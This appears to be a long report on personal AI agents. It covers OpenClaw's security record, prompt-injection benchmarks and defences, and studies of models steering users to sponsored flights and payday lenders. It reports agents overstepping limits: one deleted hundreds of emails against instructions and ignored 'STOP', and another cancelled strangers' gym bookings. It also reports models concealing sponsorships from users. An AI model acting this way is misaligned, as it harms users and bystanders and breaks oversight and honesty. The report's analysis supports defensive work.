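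Perplexity has changed its approach several times this year. In February its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, likened local agents with broad file access to malware, according to Fortune (2026). In June the company showed a system that automatically divided work between device and cloud, sometimes mid-task, according to heise online's *Perplexity automatically distributes AI computing power between device and cloud*. September's Hybrid Compute, for Macs, lets users either process private files locally and the rest in the cloud or upload everything, according to Android Authority. The user approves the transfer, but the company sets the rules for when to ask for approval. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity's new local-first AI runs on your PC* notes that users of Portable Computer don't set their own routing rules, and calls for more detail on what the agent can access.

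Permission requests only help if people read them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of permission requests from agents, only 3 of 16 participants said they read the requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. The sample is tiny, but the habit is easy to understand. If an agent asks 20 times a day and the user would, on reflection, object to one request in 200, the user has to catch one bad request every ten days among 199 harmless ones.

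Even a user who reads an approval request carefully may not know what data it would send. To choose among 30 fares, a cloud model needs the fares and the user's preferences, but the harness may also add a letter from the user's clinic because it mentions flying. A user who sees only "Send this step to a stronger model?" can't tell that the letter is included. A better request would show the exact text and name the recipient, though on a long task that could mean reading several pages. The user also has no easy way to tell whether the local model needs help.

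A single data-sharing setting would not suit everybody. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people to imagine training a future assistant and to decide which data it could share with which apps. *PrivacySIM* (2026) reports that the study's 203 American participants differed widely, and that the same person would share their location with one app but not another. The 2025 study first asked participants about their privacy concerns, partly to make them more careful, so people in a hurry probably share more.

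*Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the agent learn what its user would allow. It would start with a guess about how the user weighs benefits against privacy risks, update the guess after each answer, and ask only when it is uncertain or the situation is new. Maeda and colleagues object that such an agent knows little at the start, and that people who care about privacy still disclose things carelessly. An agent that learns from their behaviour would learn the carelessness too.

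Standing rules partly avoid both problems. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* lets people set limits such as "never access files outside /project/", and the agent took 41.9% of its actions under permission the user had already given. A local model can also remove private details before a question goes to the cloud. People who tried this in *Guarding Your Conversations* (2025) strongly agreed that it had filtered out their private information, but their agreement doesn't show that it had. For the flight, a rule that nothing from the clinic ever leaves the machine seems safer than a filter or a daily series of questions.

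### Cloud processing in sealed hardware

Apple takes another approach with Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 for requests that are too hard for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains why ordinary end-to-end encryption can't protect them: the model has to read a request to answer it. Apple therefore tries to build servers that nobody can look into, including its own staff. A request goes through four steps:

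1. The phone checks that a server holds a valid certificate and runs software whose fingerprint appears in a public log.
2. It encrypts the request so that only a small set of the servers it has checked can read it.
3. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, so an attacker can't easily steer one person's requests to a compromised server.
4. The server answers and deletes the request. It has no remote login for staff and no general-purpose log, and it discards the encryption keys for its data storage whenever it restarts.

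Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can examine it. In *PCC* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits judged the design far better than many others. It also pointed out that Apple can fulfill its promise to keep no user data only if it uses the system to answer requests, and not to train models on them.

In 2026 Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found a flaw in Apple's servers that handle AI requests from phones. Apple paid him $150,000 for the discovery, which he describes in Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). A program that installs software when a server starts checked only the first bytes of a file. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* says he hid extra files beside a genuine Apple package and used them to redirect the server's activity records to his own machine. He could see which app had sent a request,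 the type of task and the length of the text, but not the text itself. More worryingly, the check that phones rely on gave the same result for the altered server as for an intact one. He worked in Apple's research environment, not on servers with real users, and Apple has fixed the flaw.

Private Cloud Compute now depends on more companies, because in June 2026 Apple began extending it to Google's data centres, with Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the system's requirements are unchanged and the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer preview. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, the system relies on checks rooted in hardware from at least two independent makers. iPhone users can export a report of the requests their phone has sent, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data*.

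With sealed hardware, a user trusts Apple to sign trustworthy software, the chip makers to build secure chips, and researchers to notice when something is wrong. With Portable Computer, they trust their own judgement at each request and, after they click "yes", the cloud company's ordinary promises. The sealed servers are probably safer for someone who approves every request without reading it, while a local model is better for someone who refuses every transfer. The two methods could work together, with a local agent that asks permission before sending a step to a sealed server. But sealed hardware only keeps data confidential, and Apple still decides how the assistant behaves, as it does with the models on its devices.

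### Other people's letters

All of these methods require permission from only one person, but other people wrote most of what is in an inbox. Maria sent her invitation to a friend and did not agree to let an agent read it, let alone a cloud model.

Contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms under which people shared it. A fact can therefore be private even if several people know it. Zhang and colleagues list the five things that define a flow: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared (the transmission principle).

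Suppose Maria's invitation mentions that her father is ill and may not be able to travel. She shares this health information with her friend on the unspoken understanding that the friend will be considerate and not pass it on. If the friend's local agent reads the email to find the wedding date, the friend is still effectively the only recipient. If the harness includes the whole email in a step for a cloud model, the company running that model becomes a new recipient. The friend's click on "allow" doesn't fix this, because the expectation of privacy was Maria's. Sending only "Lisbon, arrive by Friday evening" would get the same help without breaking that expectation.

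Puda has the same difficulty. An extension that saves the text of every page would also save every email its user opens in webmail, unless the user excludes the site. A personal adapter trained on a mailbox can contain other people's secrets in its weights.

The theory is less helpful when the norms are unsettled. People who write to a Gmail address know, or could know, that Google stores their message and scans it for spam. Some may soon expect agents to read their mail too. Norms protect nobody if they follow whatever companies do, but even a useful spam filter would violate norms that never changed. A reasonable test is whether the sender would object on learning of the new recipient. Maria would probably object more to the cloud company than to the program on her friend's laptop.

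The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't apply when an individual processes personal data for a "purely personal or household activity". This household exemption lets people keep address books and write about their friends without the legal duties of a company, and it should normally cover an agent that reads its owner's mail at home to plan a trip. The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means for such activities, so if the agent sends a friend's email to a cloud model, the owner may remain exempt, but the cloud company has to comply with the GDPR.

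The EU's Court of Justice has read the household exemption narrowly. In 2003 it ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues, including one woman's foot injury, on a web page. The court held that the exemption does not cover publication to an unlimited number of people. In 2014 it ruled that František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, could not rely on the exemption for a security camera that also filmed the public street, even though he had installed it to protect his family.

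Neither case involved an agent, but both suggest when an agent's user might lose the exemption. An agent that posts the guest list on a public page would be close to Lindqvist's case, and one that continuously collects information about strangers may resemble Ryneš's camera. The exemption more clearly excludes professional and commercial activity. A self-employed translator whose agent reads both personal mail and clients' mail has the same duties as a company for the clients' data, wherever the model runs.

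Under the GDPR, a company that holds Maria's email must secure it and, in many cases, tell her what it has and delete it on request. The exemption frees her friend from all of these duties, so when the agent moves from a company's servers to the friend's home, Maria loses the party she could hold to account.

### Records as evidence

A personal agent also creates new records about its user that other people may want to read. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal trial judge in New York ruled on whether a person's exchanges with a public AI service are legally privileged, in what he believed was the first American case on the question. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had used the consumer version of Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning that he was the target of an investigation. He later shared the reports with his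 lawyers. The FBI found about 31 of these documents among the papers and devices it seized at his home.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Rakoff found that it didn't apply, first because Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice from it, though Rakoff considered this a closer question. Rakoff added that Heppner had given up any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by typing it into Claude. The work product doctrine, which protects preparation for a case, didn't apply either, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to prepare the reports and the reports did not reflect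 the lawyers' strategy at the time.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who uses an AI translator would also lose the privilege. Rakoff wrote in the ruling that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reads the case narrowly, as one about using a consumer service on one's own initiative, and cites two other federal rulings from 2026, *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, that protected AI-assisted material as work product. In *Warner*, the person preparing the material was representing themselves.

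With a local model, no company would have received Heppner's text, which would have changed the argument about confidentiality. His reports would have looked more like private notes for a meeting with a lawyer. Rakoff distinguished the reports from such notes because Heppner had first shared his with a third party. But a local model isn't a lawyer either, and Heppner would still have acted without his lawyers' direction. A local model might have helped him claim privilege, but it wouldn't have guaranteed it.

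A local model would not have kept Heppner's documents from the FBI, which took them from his home and not from Anthropic. The Supreme Court decided in 2014 that American police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. The FBI had a warrant in this case, and Heppner's lawyers did not challenge it. In a civil case, the other side can request relevant files that a person controls, which can include an AI agent's notes and logs. Deleting them once a lawsuit or investigation is likely can itself be an offence.

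Investigators can demand a user's data from a cloud company, sometimes with an order that forbids the company to tell the user. If the agent is fully local, they have to go to the user for its records, so the user knows about the demand and can call a lawyer. Outside services the agent uses, such as a fare search or a mail provider, still keep their own records.

Logs help users check an agent's loyalty, but they also put privacy at risk. A thief, an opposing lawyer or a former spouse can use the same log that would expose a hidden $410 ticket to learn what the user was doing and when. Most people don't need the fares from a trip two years ago, so it makes sense to delete such logs on a fixed schedule, and to stop deleting them when a legal dispute begins.

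### Security and backup at home

With a cloud agent, the vendor's staff install security updates, replace failed disks and watch for intruders. With a local agent, nobody does this work unless the user does. A software company can supply a good sandbox, as Perplexity does with Portable Computer, which stops the agent from using its tools if the sandbox isn't available. But the company can't make the owner install updates, and it doesn't know who else uses the laptop.

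Theft is the simplest danger. An agent's notes are often plain text files, so anyone who can read the disk can read them. Encrypting the whole disk protects them if a thief takes the computer while it is switched off, but does little if the computer is on and unlocked, which is how people tend to leave a machine whose agent runs all day. Encryption also doesn't stop attacks that trick a running agent into handing over the data.

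Users are responsible for their own backups. A failed disk can destroy years of notes and a personal adapter, along with the records needed to train a new one. A synced cloud folder is the easy solution, but it sends everything to a company that can often read it. Users can instead encrypt the backup before uploading it, or keep an encrypted drive at a relative's house. Either way, they need to store the key somewhere other than the computer being backed up, because no vendor can reset it for them. When they delete something from the agent's notes, they also have to delete it from every backup.

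## OpenClaw and the security of self-hosted agents

Many people have installed OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on the user's machine and takes orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a small tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026) traced its later names through the project's version history: CLAWDIS from 3 December, Clawdbot from January, Moltbot from 27 January and OpenClaw from 30 January. Anthropic had complained that "Clawdbot" was too close to Claude, and Steinberger never liked the name "Moltbot". According to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian chronology of the project's security problems, Steinberger admits that he built it with AI within weeks, without much testing or thought for security.

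In February 2026 OpenAI hired Steinberger and promised that a foundation would look after the program (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The foundation is now an American non-profit. OpenAI is one of its major donors, and Steinberger still makes the program's technical decisions while working at OpenAI. This is a potential conflict of interest, since OpenAI sells a competing agent, Dots. The open-source licence limits the risk because anyone can copy the program and develop it independently.

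By 26 August about 388,000 people had starred OpenClaw on GitHub, and users had made 81,000 copies of its code (GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*). The foundation says users create 4.5 million new agents a week, but OpenClaw's announcement doesn't give the number still in use. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, is simpler to install. Microsoft has built a product on the same code.

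### Files at home, model in the cloud

OpenClaw keeps its memory on the user's disk, in text files and a small database. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the model usually runs in the cloud. In May, Xakep listed Claude Opus as the default model.

Many users have since chosen cheaper models. OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to hundreds of cloud models, counted 10.5 trillion tokens of OpenClaw traffic in its monthly figures for early December (OpenRouter's *OpenClaw*). Most of the ten most popular models in that traffic, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, have open weights, but OpenRouter's users run them on companies' servers. The figures leave out people who run the model at home, so they can't show how common that is.

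Cost is one reason to use the cloud. OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends at least two top-end Mac Studios or similar hardware, at about $30,000 or more, which is several times the price of any machine in the OpenJarvis comparison. It describes a single 24 GB graphics card as enough only for lighter work. The guide recommends large models partly because small or heavily compressed ones are easier to trick.

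### What has gone wrong

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It deleted hundreds, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*. She typed "STOP OPENCLAW" on her phone, but the agent kept going until she ran to her Mac mini to stop it.

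In a post that Willison quotes, Yue explains that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older text with a summary to make room, and her instruction was lost without any attacker being involved. A local model would not have prevented this, and one with a smaller context would have needed compaction sooner. A rule in the harness that blocks deletion until the user clicks "yes" would have worked, because compaction shortens the model's input and doesn't change the program's code.

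An agent can also serve its user in ways that harm other people. In August Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent that had discovered it could cancel strangers' reservations on an Australian gym's booking website. It tested this on the person at the top of the waiting list and reported that its user had moved from fourth place to third.

Harmful add-ons are a separate problem, because users install them themselves. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are folders of instructions and code that people share on the site ClawHub. An audit found 824 malicious skills there, about a fifth of the total, according to TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem*. Some stole passwords, and others used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. The article also points readers to a paid hosting service, so its figures deserve some caution, but Xakep reports hundreds of malicious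 skills too.

ClawHub now scans skills with tools from VirusTotal, Nvidia and Tencent (OpenClaw's blog). Honest developers sometimes have to appeal because the scanner wrongly flags their skills. OpenClaw says about 460 of the more than 700 moderation cases its team closed in one month this spring were such appeals.

Other users exposed their installations to the whole internet through a mistake in the set-up. OpenClaw's gateway, the program that receives orders for the agent, should normally accept them only from the user's own machine. TechTarget reports that the security company Bitsight found 679 exposed installations on 27 January and 31,674 on 8 February. *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March that found more than 500,000 exposed installations, of which over 15,000 had known flaws that let an outsider run commands. The counts come from different scans, so they give only a rough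 idea of the growth.

Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly examined a few dozen exposed installations by hand. Eight had no protection at all, and one would have let a stranger take over the owner's account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. O'Reilly, who now advises OpenClaw on security, said in an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, "There's no perfectly secure set-up".

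Keeping the gateway off the public internet didn't always protect the agent. The security company Oasis found that a malicious website could take control of an agent if its owner just visited the page. The site could reach the gateway through the owner's browser and guess the password (TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*). Running a local model can add a second server to protect. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) measured how many people had left Ollama, a program for running models locally, open to the internet, and listed known flaws in Ollama that could let attackers read files or run code.

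In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing leaks and unauthorised deletion of data, among other concerns. Official attitudes were mixed, however. Infosecurity Magazine reported that a month earlier, thousands of people had attended OpenClaw training run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission.

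### Private data, strangers' text and the power to act

An attacker can attempt prompt injection even when the agent has no malicious add-ons or open gateway. A language model receives its instructions, the user's request and the emails it has looked up as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the parts it should obey from the rest. Anyone who can email the user can therefore try to give the agent orders.

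Suppose a stranger's email tells the flight agent to forward the letter from the clinic. The attack can succeed only if the agent reads strangers' mail, has access to the letter and can send messages. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) applies a slightly broader "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change something outside itself, whether by sending messages, deleting files or buying tickets. OpenClaw has all three by design, as does almost any agent that can usefully book a flight from an inbox.

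Hosting the agent at home changes who processes a stranger's email, but the email can still contain malicious instructions. An attack can also do more damage there. Muse runs on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, whereas an OpenClaw agent without a sandbox may be able to read every file on its owner's laptop.

Planted instructions are already common on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 15,387 of them on 11,722 pages, 87% of them invisible to a human reader. Most were meant to disrupt AI programs that copy or summarise pages, and only a few were meant to extract data. They were comparatively rare on air travel sites and more common on shopping sites, including the most popular ones. The study covers only public web pages, but someone who wants a particular person's data would more likely send an email.

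### How well small models resist

Several tests from 2026 can be used to compare models people can run at home with the leading cloud models. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 real injections. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid instructions in documents that models were converting into compliance records, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) attacked agents doing legal work, some of them in OpenClaw. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

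| Test | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Small models: 4.2% | 0.6% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: 84% to 90% | GPT-4o: 55.8%; Claude Sonnet 5: 10.7% |
| *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* | A 120-billion-parameter model: 30.9% | Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw: 12.5%; GPT-5.2 in OpenClaw: 65.0% |

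The open-weight models did worse than the best closed model in every test, but the gap varies a lot. The three models that failed at least 84% of the time date from 2024 or earlier, so that test compares models of different ages as well as sizes. A test of newer models is more relevant to someone choosing a home model now. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks, using a program that rewrites failed attacks. More than 90% of the program's 34 techniques worked at least once against Qwen3.6-35B. Claude Haiku 5.5, the other model tested, was more robust, but some attacks succeeded against it too.

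Model size explains only part of the difference in how often attacks succeed. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 42.5% on one with 14 billion, but only 27.1% on a Llama model with 8 billion. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded less often against a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (10.4%) than against a Gemma model with 27 billion (13.8%). Differences in training probably matter more than a few billion parameters. A model can also resist for the wrong reason. The 120-billion-parameter model in DTap did better than GPT-5.2 partly because it overlooked the planted text.

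So a user who moves from Claude Opus 4.6 to a small local model probably gives up a lot of protection, but one who moves from GPT-5.2 may give up little or none. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* is more categorical. It advises against giving small models tools or an inbox that strangers can write to, but describes them as fine for an assistant that only chats and reads trusted text.

Open weights also help attackers, who can download the user's exact model and practise on it for as long as they like without a company noticing. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that one automated method succeeded 45.2% of the time against a Qwen model, and that attacks optimized on open models' weights didn't transfer to frontier models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition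 in which 95 attacks that beat an open-weight Qwen model failed against every closed model, so someone who switches from one of those cloud models to that Qwen model becomes vulnerable to them.

The cloud models weren't safe either. The competition drew 464 people, who made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and also gave no sign of it in its reply. Every model failed at least sometimes, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% adds up if an attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

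1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

At 8.5% per attempt, an attacker who keeps trying is almost certain to succeed. Participants could see the conversation and the agent's responses, which a real attacker usually can't, so these odds overstate the risk to an ordinary inbox. But they are high enough to make it unwise to rely on the choice of model alone for protection, whether the agent runs at home or in the cloud.

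### Defences and what they cost

A sandbox limits the damage from a successful attack. A hijacked agent in a sandbox can't open a tax folder outside it, but it can still misuse any mail account the user has connected. The drawback is that the agent can't tidy the user's files or operate other programs on the computer. OpenClaw leaves its sandbox off by default, even in version 2.0, which also stores passwords and keys unencrypted (ClawBeat, *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire*, 2026).

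It is unclear how much the sandbox would help. In the study *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects that they had switched off the guardrails and used no sandbox. His objection is fair if the study is judged as a test of how secure OpenClaw can be, but many owners also run it without a sandbox.

Narrow permissions can stop an attack from reaching anything valuable. OpenClaw suggests giving untrusted mail to a separate "reader" agent without tools, which passes a summary to the main agent. The summary can still carry a planted instruction, so letting the reader fill in only fixed fields would be safer. For the wedding, the reader would open Maria's invitation and return a date and a city, and a second agent with no access to the inbox would search for fares. A planted instruction could then, at worst, make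 the reader return the wrong date or city.

This sacrifices some usefulness. If Maria's invitation also mentions a hotel discount, the second agent will not receive that information. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a review of threats and countermeasures, also notes that restricting an agent's tools can make it less useful. Steinberger writes that tightening OpenClaw's security took features away from ordinary users, mostly to stop threats that arise when several people share an agent.

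Asking the user to confirm actions protects against both attackers and accidents like Yue's, but in personal set-ups OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval by default (OpenClaw's documentation). People who have to approve everything soon click "Always Allow", so it makes sense to ask only before steps that are hard to undo, such as paying, permanently deleting mail or writing to someone new. For the flight, that could mean a single click before payment. Checking afterwards is a poor substitute, because the successful attacks in the competition left no trace in the agent's reply, and few people read the full log.

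The agent must also be unable to change the rule that makes it ask. Before version 2026.4.23, a hijacked model with access to a particular tool could change OpenClaw's security settings, and the changes survived a restart, according to an advisory on OSV, a public database of software flaws. The developers had kept a list of settings the model must not change, but they did not add new settings to it as they appeared. They replaced it with a list of settings the model may change, and OpenClaw now refuses changes to any others.

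The remaining defence is to help the model tell instructions from data. OpenClaw puts markers around outside text and labels it as untrusted. It also removes strings of characters that some self-hosted model servers would process as the boundary between two messages. Cloud companies do similar filtering themselves, so removing these strings matters more for local models.

Labels help only a little. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study that counted how many distinct vulnerabilities each of three methods removed:

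| Method | How it works | Vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 7.3% |
| PI-Guard | Looks for planted instructions | 12.5% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for actions it takes anyway | 18.8% |

MELON's second run also takes time, which is a drawback on a laptop that already needs minutes to complete a task. Damianakis and Psounis cite an evaluation of 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most were originally reported to let almost no attacks through, but once attackers adapted to them, most failed more than 90% of the time.

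Permissions and confirmations are therefore the better use of effort for someone running an agent at home. They still work when the model has been fooled, and the user doesn't have to predict what the attack will look like. They matter most with a small local model, which is more likely to be fooled.

### Updates without a vendor

Between 10 January and 30 April, people filed 1,309 security reports about OpenClaw. The team rejected 746 as invalid and published 535, nearly five a day. Steinberger complains that researchers gain more from reporting a frightening flaw than from fixing one, and 95 of the 109 reports marked "critical" were invalid. But many of the genuine flaws had common causes. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) examined 180 of the project's security issues and found repeated failures to separate trusted from untrusted parts. The security firm Trail of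 Bits later confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them serious and none critical, and found that permissions often got lost as a request passed through several steps. OpenClaw has fixed all of the 24 that needed action (ClawBeat, *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit*, 2026).

The developers fixed the flaw that Oasis found within 24 hours of learning about it, but owners were protected only once they upgraded to version 2026.2.25 or later. For people who want fewer changes, OpenClaw now offers a monthly release that receives security fixes without new features. OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* promises support for each monthly release until the next appears, and for at least a month. An owner who doesn't update for a few months may therefore be running a version that no longer gets fixes.

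Updating can also break things. After two releases in April caused trouble, the project published an apologetic post about its "rough week". Owners whose agent has stopped working after an update have a reason to put off the next one. The updater now checks that a new version can read the user's existing databases before installing it (OpenClaw's documentation). It doesn't upgrade Node, the software OpenClaw runs on (OpenClaw's release notes).

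A fully local set-up needs even more attention. The owner also has to update Ollama, and the model keeps its weaknesses until the owner downloads a better one, whereas a cloud company can improve its model's resistance to attacks for all users overnight. The owner can pay a hosting service or ask a relative to handle this maintenance, but whoever installs the updates can also change what the agent does.

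## Paid recommendations and who writes the agent's instructions

A company that wants its agent to favour a partner airline can add an instruction to the system prompt. Two studies from 2026 tested how models respond to such instructions.

### A sponsored flight at twice the price

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. In the system prompt, they told the model that the booking company had deals with certain airlines and encouraged it to favour their flights, but didn't require it to. A user asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai on a fixed date. The model could choose between two flights with similar schedules, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

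The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward a particular airline can't explain the results. They also varied how wealthy the user seemed, through details such as an occupation, and whether the model reasoned before it answered. They ran 100 trials of each combination.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two other wordings of the system prompt made no significant difference.

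On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. In another test, the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, and the models still recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time.

Larger models favoured the user more in the Claude and Gemini families, but less in the three open-weight families (Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama). Someone who buys a bigger computer to run a larger open model may therefore get an agent that is more capable but also easier for a sponsor to steer.

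### Undisclosed sponsors and payday loans

In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsor's flight in at least some trials. GPT-5.1 did so in 81% to 94% of trials, depending on the set-up, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. But when the models mentioned the sponsor's flight, they left out its price in 21% of cases on average and the sponsorship in 65%.

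The third experiment tested whether models would promote something likely to harm the user. A person in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost. The instruction applied only when promoting them was necessary for the user's benefit, so a model could have followed it without mentioning the lenders. Nine of the ten models tested recommended them at least 60% of the time.

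| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship | Promoted payday lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | At least 60% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | At least 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of these five models to favour a sponsor, and it almost never promoted the lenders. But when it did mention a sponsor's flight, it was also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship. Users therefore can't assume there are no sponsors just because a model doesn't mention any.

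### The same test on models people can run at home

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated these experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other cost $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B.

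Qwen3.5-9B is the laptop model that did so well at everyday chores in the OpenJarvis tests. With the middle of each price range, the sponsored flight cost $750 more. A user who always followed this model's advice would lose, on average,

0.81 × $750 ≈ $610 per booking

The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on another model, the judge, which read each answer and decided which flight it recommended. Three judges given the same 1,000 answers produced average rates of 47%, 65% and 71%, so the models often recommended the sponsored flight whichever judge is right. The judges' results differed even more on whether an answer had concealed the sponsorship. An early version of the test gave a rate of only 4.7% because the judge used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing.

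The ten open-weight models promoted payday lenders in 95.8% of trials, according to a program that searched their answers for two lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan". The program also counted answers that warned against such loans. Maier and colleagues read 30 random answers and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty answers are too few to establish that, because even if the program had miscounted none of them, the true share of errors could be as high as about 10%. Even with that many errors, the models would have promoted payday lenders in more than 80% of trials.

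Maier and colleagues then tested what a user could do about the steering. They left the company's system prompt alone and added one short request to the user's message.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
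| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking the model to play a different role worked worst and had no effect on a small Gemma 4 model. Asking for a table worked best, but that prompt also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, so the table may explain only part of the improvement. The instruction is a drawback for someone who cares about more than price. A user who would gladly pay $60 extra for a direct flight to Lisbon could ask for just the table and choose the flight themselves.

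The request also helps only people who know to make it. A user of Hermes Agent could write it into SOUL.md once and have it apply to every search. The request is unlikely to help someone in financial distress who asks for advice and is not comparing offers. For that case, Maier and colleagues think the only remedy is to train models to refuse.

### What control of the system prompt changes

AI companies train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, because businesses that build on a model need it to follow their rules. In a vendor's product, the model therefore puts the vendor's wishes ahead of the user's. When the user writes the system prompt, the same training favours the user.

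The experiments suggest that the models were following the instruction and not pursuing money for the company. Wu and colleagues told the models the user's wealth and the commission rate, and described the chance of a sponsored recommendation with this formula:

P = σ(α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price)

Here, σ converts a number into a probability, α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsor, and β and γ are the model's weights on the user's loss and the company's commission. Suppose the flights cost $600 and $1,350. The extra $750 counts as a loss of 0.75 for a user who has $1,000, but less than 0.004 for one who has $200,000. The company's commission on the expensive flight is $13.50 at 1% and $270 at 20%.

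Most models responded more weakly and less consistently to the commission than to the user's loss. When Maier and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the commission rate changed the results by only a few percentage points, but the user's wealth had a much larger effect. At a 1% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users with $500 and 93% of users with $200,000. It seems to have treated the request to favour sponsors as a rule to follow whenever the user could afford it.

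If so, a user who runs the harness can remove this kind of steering by leaving sponsors out of the prompt. Maier and colleagues did not test the agents without sponsors, so their study does not show how far the 46.9% would fall. It would probably fall a long way, because the flights differed mainly in price, but it might not reach zero, since some agents steer users according to their wealth even without a sponsor.

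Leaving the sponsor out seems much safer than keeping it and adding an order to be loyal to the customer. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, most shifted towards the customer, but many did so only partially. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. In the replication, the same kind of order reduced GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table reduced it to zero.

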